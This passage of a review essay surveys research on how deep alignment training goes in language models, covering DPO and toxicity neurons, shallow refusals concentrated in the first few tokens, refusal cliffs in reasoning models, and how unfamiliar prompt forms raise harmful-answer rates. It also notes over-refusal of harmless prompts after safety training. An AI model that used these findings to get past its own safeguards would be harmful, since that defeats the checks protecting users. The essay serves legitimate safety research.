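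Lee and colleagues note that Jain and colleagues found the opposite arrangement, with wrappers concentrated in late layers, and suggest that DPO's KL penalty explains the difference. The penalty keeps the model close to the original, whereas ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and can make large local changes. This explanation is plausible but untested. The penalty applies to the model's output probabilities and restricts the weights only indirectly, and the two studies also used different tasks and models.

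### A dispute about the toxic neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later disputed part of this account in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They agreed that DPO hardly changes the weights, but denied that reduced activity in toxic neurons explains most of the effect. They examined GPT-2 medium and three newer models using activation patching, which means copying activations from one network into another to measure their effect. In each original model, they set chosen neurons to the average activity those neurons had after DPO.

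The table gives toxicity scores. The last column shows a separate experiment that did not use the DPO-trained model. The team chose 55% of the neurons and changed the activity of each by 1% in the direction that should reduce toxicity.

| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four neuron groups patched | 1% change to 55% of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.203 |
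| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.125 |

The 256 most toxic neurons accounted for about 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral, and around 3% or less in the other two models. The rest came from small shifts throughout the network, as some neurons that promote toxic text became less active and some that counter it became more active. Yang and colleagues sort these helpful shifts into four groups, according to whether the neuron promotes or counters toxicity and whether its activity was initially positive or slightly negative. Patching all four groups came close to DPO's effect in two models and exceeded it in the other two. The patch could exceed DPO's effect because it left out the 42% to 48% of neurons that DPO moved in the wrong direction.

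The last column is probably the most striking result. Changing about half the neurons by 1% each, with no training, reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO did, although the models' text also matched real Wikipedia passages slightly less well. Anyone who measured only the size of the changes would have expected almost no effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that harmful capabilities are "merely thinly masked" and that a small disturbance anywhere in the network might release them. The first claim has good support, since DPO leaves the weights behind toxic text nearly unchanged. The second is a conjecture, because their experiments tested ways to reduce toxicity in the original models, not how easily a disturbance restores it after DPO. A change spread over 200,000 neurons might be harder to undo than one that depends on ten.

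The patch held each neuron at one fixed value across all prompts, and this was enough to reproduce most or all of DPO's effect. So on these prompts the models may have learned something closer to a constant push away from rude language than a judgement about each case. However, all the prompts were chosen to provoke toxic text, so the experiment couldn't show whether the push is weaker on prompts that don't provoke such text.

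There is a mathematical reason to expect something like a constant push. A model's probability for a token y is exp(h · e_y) divided by a normalising term, where h is the final hidden state and e_y is the vector for that token. When we compare a preferred token with a rejected one, the normalising terms cancel:

log p(preferred) − log p(rejected) = h · ( e_preferred − e_rejected )

Moving h along the difference between the two token vectors widens this gap fastest, and that direction is the same for every prompt. *MetaSteer* (2026) uses this to approximate DPO as adding one fixed direction to the hidden state. The identity is exact, but it covers only one pair of tokens at one position. Extending it to a whole training run is an approximation that holds for small changes, and the paper does not present it as a measurement of what DPO does.

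A uniform change to the input of a nonlinear network can produce behaviour that looks selective, because its effect can depend on the prompt. In GPT-2 medium, the shift in x matters most on prompts that would have activated a toxic neuron and makes little difference on others.

### Which layers carry the change

The gating hypothesis predicts that alignment training acts in the model's late layers. In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) tested this by patching whole layers between Llama 3.2 1B and its instruction-tuned version, using 80 pairs of answers that people had ranked for helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, Chaudhury measured how strongly the base model favoured the better answer, as the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, before and after replacing one layer's activations with the tuned model's.

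The effect was concentrated in the middle of the 16-layer network, with little in the early or late layers. Four components were enough to reproduce it. When Chaudhury broke the middle layer's activations down into independent components and copied over only the four largest, the preference moved by 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the complete set of activations.

If the result is right, it is evidence against a gate at the end of the network, because about half of the layers still had to run after the patch. A change that is simple in this sense isn't necessarily superficial. Suppose one number in a middle layer represents whether a request is harmful, and every later layer uses it in planning an answer. Changing that number would be about the simplest change possible, but it could alter the whole plan.

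The result needs replication, though. It comes from one author, one pair of small models and 80 examples. The paper names layer 8 as the important one but reports the four-component result for layer 9. The four components hold about 15% of the variation according to the text, but 98.6% according to a table. The paper also describes the tuned model as supervised fine-tuned, then labels the comparison as base versus DPO. The small effect of late layers is also puzzling. Replacing the last layer's activations should give almost the same output as the tuned model, so if that barely changes the preference, the large effect in the middle layers may partly come from joining mismatched halves of the two models.

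*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the largest, a standard measure of similarity between the two networks' activations stayed above 0.98 through layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 by the last layer. The weights also changed most near the last layer. These results appear to strongly support a late gate, but any claim about layers calls for caution.

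Then the team tried fine-tuning only some of the layers. Training just the middle layers of a 7B model gave 37.5% on school mathematics problems, against 28% for training every layer, as is usual. Training only the top fifth or the bottom fifth made results worse. The layers that change most in ordinary fine-tuning were therefore not the most useful ones to change. A small early change can also grow as later layers build on it, so we should expect the biggest differences near the end wherever the important change happened. The models in this study had only supervised fine-tuning, and mathematics is a skill, so the finding gives reason for caution about the method but doesn't show where any trained value is located.

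### Political content in Llama 3.1 8B

Refusals and swear words are fairly easy to detect in a single sentence. Political neutrality is a better test of whether training changes the substance of an answer, because a model can show partisanship through what it mentions. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 84 unfinished sentences, most of them about politics, history or science.

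The base model often took a side. It continued a sentence about the conservative Heritage Foundation in the Foundation's own voice, and did the same for the American Civil Liberties Union. The Instruct model described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions. The base model also argued for a right to abortion, while the Instruct model called the topic complex and summarised the arguments.

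Tam used a probe trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to find a direction in layer 18 of 32 that separates Republican from Democratic text. Across the 84 prompts, the base model's scores along this direction ranged from −0.5 to 1.25, while the Instruct model's ranged only from about −0.01 to 0.39. Tam also used a sparse autoencoder to break the layer's activity down into features, and identified five for recognisable political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or advocacy of progressive legislation. These five features were occasionally active in the base model but were at zero on every prompt in the Instruct model.

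In a final experiment, Tam added some of these features to each model's activations while it was writing. With the anti-Biden feature added, the base model called federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the Instruct model still described them neutrally. Tam concludes that RLHF left the partisan structure in place but cut its connection to the text, so the model's neutral output conceals that structure.

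The evidence for the first half of this conclusion is weaker than it appears. Tam notes that the steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models. But the score is a fixed calculation on the activations, so adding the same vector changes it equally in any network, whether or not the network represents partisanship. The probe also came from the Instruct model, and Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all. Two other results are better evidence that the structure survives. The probe separates the two parties' tweets very well in the Instruct model, and in Tam's earlier work, amplifying the whole partisan direction reversed this model's political stance. The reversal also makes it hard to say that training completely cut the connection between the political features and the output. Training seems to have made the model much less sensitive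 to those features, though a strong enough push along the main direction still changes what it says.

The mask description also fits the measurements poorly. If the Instruct model generated partisan text internally and then neutralised it, the political features should be active halfway through the network, but they were inactive by layer 18. On an average prompt, only 28% of the features active in one model were also active in the other, so the two networks were already processing the same sentence quite differently with 14 layers to go. We would expect this from bypassing or from conditioning. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the features came from tweets and may not describe an assistant's writing style well, and because content could still arise later while the model writes. The comparison also can't separate the effects of RLHF from those of the instruction-tuning the same model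 received.

All of this evidence comes from fairly small models. The largest preference-trained model in any of the experiments, Llama 2 Chat, has 13 billion parameters, and GPT-2 medium has 355 million. Tam points out that outside researchers can't repeat such work on ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, because their developers don't release the weights. Current frontier models also receive far more reinforcement learning than any of these models did, and nobody has shown that it has the same effects inside the network.

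Within those limits, the studies consistently show that the mechanisms behind an unwanted behaviour usually survive alignment training. They give much less support to the stricter claim that the network still uses those mechanisms and suppresses the result. The clearest example of such continued use was a model that needed the old count to produce the new one. In the toxicity and political studies, training had changed the computation well before the last layer, which is enough for premise 3 in its thin sense. None of the experiments found a value that had reshaped a plan, but their tasks didn't require planning.

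## How far into a response alignment training reaches

Alignment training can also be shallow in the sense that it changes how a model opens a response but has little effect on the words that follow. This kind of depth is independent of which layers the training changes, because a model runs all its layers again for every token. A gate in the last layer could affect every word of a long answer, and a change in the earliest layers might matter only when the model chooses its first word.

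How far alignment training reaches into a response matters for elicitation because a model that reasons for several pages may not get to the dangerous step of a plan until near the end. If its trained values influence only the opening words, where there is nothing harmful to refuse, they have no effect on that later step.

### Comparing two models token by token

To measure this kind of depth, researchers give an aligned model and its base model the same prompt and the same first k − 1 tokens of a response. They then compare the two models' probabilities for token k:

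KL at position k = sum over all tokens v of p_aligned(v) × log( p_aligned(v) / p_base(v) )

The result is zero if the two models assign every token the same probability, and it grows as the aligned model favours tokens that are unlikely under the base model. The table shows the calculation for an invented reply to a harmful request, using natural logarithms and treating all remaining tokens as one.

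| Position | Possible token | Aligned model | Base model | KL at this position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | "I" | 95% | 10% | 2.00 |
| | "Sure" | 1% | 40% | |
| | anything else | 4% | 50% | |
| After "I cannot fulfill your" | "request" | 97% | 90% | 0.04 |
| | anything else | 3% | 10% | |

The base and aligned models almost agree about the later token, but if each wrote the whole response itself, one would probably refuse and the other would probably help. Low divergence late in a response means that the base model would continue in much the same way from the same opening. Training can still affect the later text by changing the opening.

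The measurement also depends on which text is used to compare the two models. Using the aligned model's own answers shows where training changes what the model writes, while using a harmful answer shows whether training still makes the model less likely to continue with harmful text once the answer has become harmful.

### Most token choices stay the same

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared three pairs of base and aligned models with about 7 billion parameters each. They used 800 prompts to test helpfulness and 200 to test harmlessness. The aligned model answered each prompt, always choosing its most probable next token, and the researchers checked where the base model ranked each chosen token.

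On average, 77.7% of the aligned model's tokens were also the base model's first choice, and 92.2% were among its top three. Lin and colleagues call tokens outside the top three "shifted". Most shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and the beginning of "Remember", or belonged to refusals and warnings, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Tokens that stated facts seldom shifted. In one answer about a dog breed, for example, the base model's first choices included the name Chihuahua and the dog's weight and length.

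The differences also shrank as the answers went on. Soon after the fifth token, the token the aligned model chose ranked on average within the base model's top five. Near the end of an answer, the base model's probability for that token could come close to 1.

Lin and colleagues take this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. Their results are good evidence that the knowledge comes from pretraining, but a count of tokens is much weaker evidence about values. Replacing "can" with "cannot" changes one token and may reverse the answer. In an answer of 250 tokens, 8% is 20 tokens, which is enough for every important decision in it. Part of the decline over the course of a response may also have little to do with alignment, because later words are easier to predict and any two competent models will probably make more similar predictions for them.

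The same paper's tests of Urial, its prompting method, are better evidence that the opening matters. With a plain prompt, the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 1.57 out of 5 for safety. Adding a general instruction and three example answers raised this to 4.29, and using eight examples raised it to 4.97, compared with 5.00 for the aligned Chat version. The base model could evidently already write a careful refusal, but it needed the added prompt text to start one.

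### Safety in the first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to the base and aligned versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. Aligned Llama began its responses with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and aligned Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then gave the base models, which had no safety training, openings like these and let them continue. GPT-4 judged whether the results were harmful.

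| Opening supplied to the base model | Harmful responses, Llama 2 7B | Harmful responses, Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The base models had apparently learned from ordinary text that someone who begins by declining doesn't usually go on to help. Alignment training could therefore achieve most of the safety such a test measures just by making a few opening phrases more likely.

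Qi and colleagues measured how far the aligned models' predictions diverged from the base models' along harmful answers written by a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In both model families, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted the next words much as the base model did. The safety of a response therefore depended largely on its first few tokens. If a response began badly for any reason, including chance over many samples, these models were unlikely to return to a safe answer.

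Qi and colleagues blame the way developers train models. People who write example answers for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write ones that start helping with a crime and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely trained to recover from one.

Training can suppress a harmful answer by changing only the probability of its first token. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so if training cuts the first token's probability to zero, the whole answer's probability is also zero, even if the model would be certain to write the rest after that token.

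Both studies used small models from 2023 and early 2024 that were not trained to reason at length, so their results don't show how deep alignment goes in current frontier models.

### Why later tokens may teach the model little

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, prove that under certain conditions standard training leaves the later part of a response almost unchanged. Their main assumption is that a response becomes predictable once it has begun. Beyond some position, the base model gives each next token of the training response a probability above 1 − ε, for some small ε. They call this autoregressive consistency and assume it for both refusals and harmful answers.

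The proof has three steps:

1. A network gives every token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When one token has nearly all the probability, a small change in the scores hardly alters the probabilities. The squared size of the table of derivatives that links them is below 2ε.
2. The scores can change only at a limited rate, C, as the weights change. The probabilities at a late position therefore change at a rate below C√(2ε). This means that late tokens contribute little to each update, and also that updates driven by the early tokens have little effect on late ones.
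3. After one update, the late tokens are slightly less predictable but still nearly certain, so the same reasoning applies to the next update. Over a fixed number of sufficiently small updates, the model's late predictions stay close to those of the base model.

In supervised fine-tuning, the simplest case, training pushes up the score of the correct token with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If a refusal's first word has a probability of 10%, it gets a push of 0.9, while a later word at 99% gets a push of 0.01. DPO combines a push towards the refusal with a push away from the harmful answer, and late tokens contribute little to either.

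The theorem covers only supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so it doesn't apply to reinforcement learning on answers that the model samples. It assumes plain gradient descent, although developers usually train with optimisers that rescale each update. It also assumes that training succeeds on the opening tokens, and it requires a learning rate so small that the weights can move only a short distance in total.

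The most serious gap is that Lyu and colleagues assume later tokens are nearly certain, but their measurements fall short of that. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5. They call this a "soft" version of their assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings are acceptable.

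The probability of later tokens is not high enough for the argument, though, because a response has many more late tokens than early ones. Ignoring direction, each token's push is one minus its probability. If the first five tokens each have a probability of 10%, their pushes add up to 4.5. The pushes from three hundred later tokens at 99% add up to 3, which is only modestly less. If those later tokens are at 50% instead, their pushes add up to 150.

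Predictability alone therefore can't explain the pattern in these models. Another possible factor is that refusals share a handful of openings but differ in what follows. Training updates from the opening tokens would then reinforce each other across examples, while many of the updates from later tokens would cancel. Neither paper tests this conjecture. The theorem shows one way shallow alignment can arise, but it doesn't establish that Llama 2's alignment became shallow this way.

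### Training that reaches further

If predictable data make alignment shallow, data with unpredictable tokens late in the response should make it deeper. Qi and colleagues had already tried this in 2024. They took 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training examples, the refusal followed the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, and in the other half it stood alone. A model assigns a low probability to a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, so the refusal's first words give a strong training signal wherever they appear. The researchers also included harmless requests with the model's original answers to keep the model useful.

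They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on this mixture and repeated their measurement. At later positions in harmful answers, the model diverged from the base model much more than before. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on general instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The method was still supervised fine-tuning, so the extra depth came from the data.

The KL-regularised objective doesn't require shallowness either. If we apply its exact solution only to answers that share a particular opening, we get

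p_new(rest | prompt, opening) = p_ref(rest | prompt, opening) × exp( r / β ) / Z

where r is the reward for the complete answer and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that after a harmful opening the reference model turns back to a refusal 1% of the time, and that turning back earns 5 more points of reward than carrying on. With β at 1, the ideal trained model would turn back about 60% of the time, and with β at 0.5, more than 99% of the time.

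So the ideal model recovers from bad openings if the reward model scores recovery higher. If the reward model gives every answer with a harmful opening the same low score, the formula leaves the continuations unchanged. Real training can also fall short of the ideal because the model rarely samples the openings from which it would learn to recover.

More recent work trains safety through reasoning. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) starts with models that already reason at length and briefly fine-tunes them on examples that assess a request, identify any harmful intent and explain the refusal. It then uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for assessing the risk in the reasoning, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, making the two consistent, and offering useful advice. The training mixes harmful requests with mathematics, programming and harmless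 questions. When a safety update conflicts with the update for reasoning tasks, the procedure removes the conflicting part.

Sun and colleagues then measured the divergence at each token between the trained model and the same reasoning model before safety training. They report that the divergence was high throughout responses to safety prompts, not just in the opening words, and very low on general prompts.

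The finding is encouraging, but it isn't directly comparable with the 2024 finding. Qi and colleagues compared their models with versions that had only been pretrained, and they followed harmful answers to see whether training still counteracted them. Sustained divergence could also come partly from the format of the responses. A model that has learned to work through a fixed safety assessment will differ from its earlier version for many tokens, even if a single early judgement determines the outcome. Also, the average at a late position includes only responses long enough to reach it.

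Low divergence on general prompts can also hide unwanted changes. After safety training, the 7-billion-parameter version refused about 22% of harmless but risky-sounding requests, up from about 5%, even though the team had added data to prevent such refusals.

A comparison in the same paper gives better evidence that the objective matters. Sun and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with one overall reward for a safe response, which produced safe answers but did little for the reasoning that led to them. On a benchmark that scores reasoning and answers separately, this model and the one trained with separate rewards both scored about 99% for the safety of their answers, but the single-reward model scored 27% for its reasoning, against 78% for the other.

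Shallowness therefore probably comes from particular objectives and data, and is not inherent in alignment training. We should expect it when the training examples are ordinary refusals, or when the reward depends only on the outcome of the response. Developers can extend the effect of alignment training further into a response by training on responses that start badly or by rewarding the intermediate steps.

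## What trained values do during long reasoning

Most of the models in those token-by-token comparisons began their answers immediately, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens first. Premise 4 requires trained values to hold throughout those tokens and then govern the answer.

A reasoning model may give a harmful answer because its trained values lack depth or coverage, and either would count against premise 4. It may also do so because its developer did little alignment training. That wouldn't count against the premise, because a model that never had strong values provides no evidence about whether strong values survive long reasoning.

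### Recognising harm and then complying

A model that complies with a harmful request may have missed the harm, or it may have noticed and gone ahead anyway. To find out which, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a linear probe to estimate from a model's activations whether it was going to refuse:

refusal score at token j = σ( w · h_j + b )

Here h_j is the last layer's activation at token j, the probe learns w and b, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The 256 training examples were refusals of harmful AdvBench requests and normal answers to ordinary chat prompts. The probe classified over 95% of held-out examples correctly. The researchers then applied the probe at every position in the models' reasoning.

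In models that did badly on safety tests, the score rose as the model reasoned, levelled off, and then fell abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. Yin and colleagues call this fall the refusal cliff. Before it, the score was about as high as in well-aligned models from the same families, so the unsafe models seemed to have recognised the harm about as well as the safer ones, and then complied.

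The tokens at the cliff are a fixed marker that closes the reasoning, so whatever lowers the score there must come from earlier text. Only attention heads, the parts of each layer that fetch information from earlier positions, can bring it in. Yin and colleagues passed each head's contribution through the probe separately and found a small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, that lowered the score. Switching off the heads selected by a 3% threshold reduced harmful answers to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer immediately also led to more refusals.

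These interventions are good evidence that the models could have refused, but the probe may not measure an intention to refuse. All its training examples of refusal came from harmful requests and all its examples of normal answers came from harmless ones, so it could have told them apart just by detecting a harmful topic. A high score halfway through the reasoning would then indicate only that the topic is dangerous, and a model that had planned to comply from the start might get the same score. The probe was also trained on the final token of each example, so applying it to the middle of a long trace is an extrapolation.

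Yin and colleagues also fine-tuned two small models, distilled from DeepSeek R1, on the 700 examples out of 40,000 with the largest falls. Harmful answers on one benchmark dropped from about 32% to between 3% and 5%, close to the result of training on all 40,000. This fits their view that the models needed little new knowledge. But learning a skill quickly from a few examples doesn't clearly show that a model already had it, and the same is probably true of a value. The main comparison measured only harmful answers and accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so it could not show whether the models had started refusing harmless requests.

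The cliff, where a signal present throughout the reasoning fails to reach the answer, is more likely due to weak original training than to a lack of depth. Several of the models that Yin and colleagues studied had learned to reason through distillation, which teaches skill much more directly than conduct. Long reasoning alone doesn't cause the cliff, since Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking also reason at length but had little or no cliff, and in well-aligned models the score sometimes rose at the end. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when developers neglect alignment than of whether good alignment survives elicitation.

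### When the decision to refuse forms

If thinking lets a model consider whether a request is harmful, its decision should often remain open while it thinks. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this with Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones. The harmful prompts came from difficult benchmarks because the models were nearly perfect on the standard ones. Four classifiers judged whether each final answer was a refusal.

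A probe on the activations at the first token of the reasoning predicted whether the model would refuse. Given one prompt that the model went on to refuse and one it went on to answer, the probe ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, depending on the model. The word the model wrote at that position was a much weaker predictor. The signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply at the end, so the models had apparently formed a strong tendency to refuse or answer by the time they finished reading.

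Unlike Yin and colleagues' probe, this one compared refusals and compliances among prompts of the same kind, so it couldn't succeed just by telling harmful topics from harmless ones. Still, a probe can predict an outcome that the model hasn't yet decided, because some requests are so blatant that any amount of careful thought would end in refusal. Ri and colleagues accept this and ran further tests to see what the thinking contributed.

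In one test, they sampled eight reasoning traces per prompt, cut each off at several points and drew eight final answers from each cut-off trace. If q is the share of those answers that are refusals, the measure of disagreement is

4q(1 − q)

This measure is 0 when all eight answers agree, about 0.44 when one differs, and 1 when they split evenly. Random coin flips would average 0.875. The models averaged below 0.2 after 20% of the reasoning, and lower after that. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes beyond this point.

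The measure doesn't quite show that, because it only compares answers that start from the same cut. If the model answered straight from the cut-off trace, all eight answers might be refusals at 20% and compliances at the end, and the measure would be 0 both times.

Turning thinking off altogether is a better test. Ri and colleagues drew 32 answers per prompt with thinking and 32 without, then compared the majority outcome of each set. The two matched on 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. No model improved on both harmful and harmless prompts. With thinking on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both, while GPT-OSS refused more of both.

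They also tested whether sentences that sound like deliberation affect the outcome. For example, a model might write that a request could get someone hurt, then add that the user is probably a novelist. The researchers sampled 100 answers from the reasoning before such a change of stance and 100 from after it. Only 15% to 34% of traces contained a change like this, and 71% to 92% of the changes had no statistically significant effect on the outcome, though samples of this size could easily miss a shift of a few percentage points. When a change did have a significant effect, it nearly always moved the outcome in the direction the text suggested, so the written reasoning can influence the answer.

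The opening of the reasoning can matter a great deal. In another experiment, Ri and colleagues began each model's reasoning with a short statement about safety, without changing any weights.

| Model | Complied with harmful prompts | Same, with safety statement | Refused harmless prompts | Same, with safety statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 68.2% | 6.0% | 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 30.7% | 21.2% | 49.1% |
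| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 31.9% | 38.5% | 71.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 22.5% | 44.9% | 48.8% |

The statement made every model more cautious, but it didn't reliably help them tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. With it, Phi refused harmless prompts slightly more often than harmful ones. In Qwen and Olmo, the gap between the two refusal rates widened by 11 to 12 points, which may reflect better judgement or just a lower threshold for refusing.

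These findings seem to conflict with the refusal cliff. Yin and colleagues describe models that intend to refuse until the end of their reasoning, while Ri and colleagues describe outcomes that are largely settled before the reasoning begins. Both results could be right if the two probes measure different things. A model might recognise a dangerous topic throughout its reasoning and be inclined to comply the whole time. The cliff would then mark the point where information about the topic disappears, rather than a change in the model's decision. Applying Ri and colleagues' kind of probe to the distilled R1 models would test this.

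The results suggest that the models' values act mainly as they finish reading the prompt, and that the reasoning mostly continues from that early judgement. This barely weakens premise 4 when the harm is visible in the prompt, because longer reasoning doesn't change most refusals. It is more worrying when the harm emerges only in the model's own reasoning, after the early judgement. However, more reasoning did help GPT-OSS when it had to infer a harmful objective, so a model can still recognise harm later.

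Weak original training also contributes, since Qwen3-8B complied with 87% of the harmful prompts. All four models are moderately sized and open-weight, and the experiments covered only refusal and compliance. They don't show whether larger models deliberate more, or whether honesty follows the same pattern.

### Stated values and the advice that follows

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) examined values in ordinary advice, where there is usually nothing to refuse. For each of 4,941 situations in which someone asks for guidance, a model rated whether good advice should encourage (+1), discourage (−1) or do neither (0) for each of ten general values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The model then gave advice twice, once immediately and once after four steps of written reasoning. Two other models judged which values each piece of advice encouraged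 or discouraged.

The distance between the ratings and the advice is

( |v₁ − a₁| + … + |v₁₀ − a₁₀| ) / 20

where v is the rating the model gave a value and a is the judged position of its advice. The distance is 0 for a perfect match and 1 if every value is reversed. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, averaged 0.1685 when it answered immediately and 0.1785 when it reasoned first.

Multiplying by 20 gives 3.37 points of mismatch per situation without reasoning and 3.57 with it. The difference of 0.2 points equals one value moving one step, for example from "encourage" to "neutral", in one situation out of five. Few people would notice this in the advice they received. The mismatch without reasoning was about seventeen times as large as the amount reasoning added.

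The difference is probably not due to chance. On a second measure, which scores agreement between the stated and expressed positions, reasoning lowered the scores of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B by about 0.04 each on a sample of 500 situations. Gemini 3 Flash, the newest of the four models, improved by 0.02. Random guessing would have scored about 0.3 and the models scored between 0.40 and 0.50, so reasoning removed a noticeable part of three models' lead over guessing. But because Gemini improved, we can't treat the decline as a general effect of reasoning.

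The judging also makes a small difference hard to interpret. The automated judge agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human annotators reached 0.75 when deciding which values were present and 0.81 when also scoring their direction. Random errors by the judge would mostly cancel out, but it might consistently label advice differently when that advice was written after reasoning. The distance also counts an unmentioned value as neutral. Suppose a model's stated position is that advice about changing jobs should encourage both security and achievement, but its reasoning then identifies the real problem as the user being unable to afford to lose health insurance. Advice about insurance alone would score worse than advice that mentioned both values, although it may well be better.

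Rakshit and colleagues found that GPT-4o often considered values such as power, achievement and stimulation in its reasoning but left them out of its advice. It was more likely to keep security and universalism. They suggest that RLHF taught the model to keep socially acceptable values in its answers and drop the rest. That would be a form of output gating, but they didn't compare GPT-4o with its base model, so this explanation is a guess. They also report that correcting the final advice worked better than correcting the reasoning. But the correction system used the same kind of automated judge as the evaluation, which favors any method that edits the text being scored.

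The study gives little evidence of missing depth, because reasoning had such a small effect. Coverage is hard to assess because nobody outside OpenAI knows which situations GPT-4o's alignment training included. The experiment also measures whether a model is consistent with its own ratings, which alignment training may never have aimed at. A model could be consistent about bad values, or give good advice that doesn't match its questionnaire answers.

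In *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) claim more broadly that deeper reasoning weakens alignment. But their main measure is accuracy on mathematics and logic problems with altered inputs, and the models they tested still refused nearly all plainly harmful requests when reasoning at length.

### The same request in an unfamiliar form

Trained values may depend on how a request is worded, while skills may carry over to any form the model can understand. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* by changing the form of prompts while keeping their meaning. The models first had to learn the new form, either from examples in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The researchers then measured skill on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and safety on AdvBench's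 harmful requests.

The experiments that put examples in the prompt are the ones relevant to elicitation, because they did not change the weights. Gemini 3 Flash kept nearly all its skill, losing about 7 points on one test and no more than 2 on the other two, but its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 12.0%, while its skill stayed high on two of the three tests.

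The paper gives more prominence to results from fine-tuning, where the increases were larger.

| Model | How it learned the new form | Harmful examples in the fine-tuning data | Harmful answers, ordinary form | Harmful answers, new form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Prompt only | No fine-tuning | 2.3% | 43.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Prompt only | No fine-tuning | 0% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | None | 1.7% | 40.3% |
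| Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuning | 10% | 3.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Fine-tuning | 10% | 13.3% | 74.3% |

Fine-tuning on data with harmful examples could have taught the models to give harmful answers in the new form, so the 74.3% for GPT-4.1 mini is weak evidence that its original values failed to transfer. The Llama run without harmful examples is much better evidence because it still shows a large gap. But that run also changed the weights, and fine-tuning on harmless data may weaken safety by itself.

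The prompting results may have a similar problem. In a later experiment, Li and colleagues list a Gemini prompting run under the same 10% setting, so some of the examples in its prompts may also have been harmful. If so, part of the rise to 43.0% could come from the model imitating those examples.

Other trained values also weakened in that later experiment. Gemini sided with a user's mistaken view in 68.7% of cases in the new form and 52.0% in the ordinary form. It relied on a stereotype in 15.7% of ambiguous cases, up from 2.0%.

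A lack of coverage explains these results best. The models behaved well on requests in their usual form, so the developers had trained the relevant values with some success, but those values failed on a form that training probably hadn't included. Depth is less likely to be the main cause, because the requests weren't longer or more complicated in substance. Coverage was partial, since Claude still avoided harmful answers to 88% of the requests in the new form. The difference between Claude and Gemini may come from better training or from filters that the companies run around their models. Outside researchers can't separate the effects of those filters from the effects of the weights.

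The study also shows how a safety test can mislead if it comes before elicitation. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 mini gave no harmful answers in the new form, but it also got every skill question wrong, so it was safe only because it couldn't do anything useful in that form. A tester who stopped there would have recorded a perfect safety score, but a user who later taught the model the form would have made it much less safe.

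Li and colleagues tested artificial changes to prompts, and they say their conclusions apply most directly to that setting. Whether the conclusions also hold during long reasoning is an open question. A model that reasons for many pages might drift into abbreviations and private shorthand that alignment training never covered. If the model's values depend on familiar wording, they could then weaken while its skill stayed intact.

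### Why training graders should not see the reasoning

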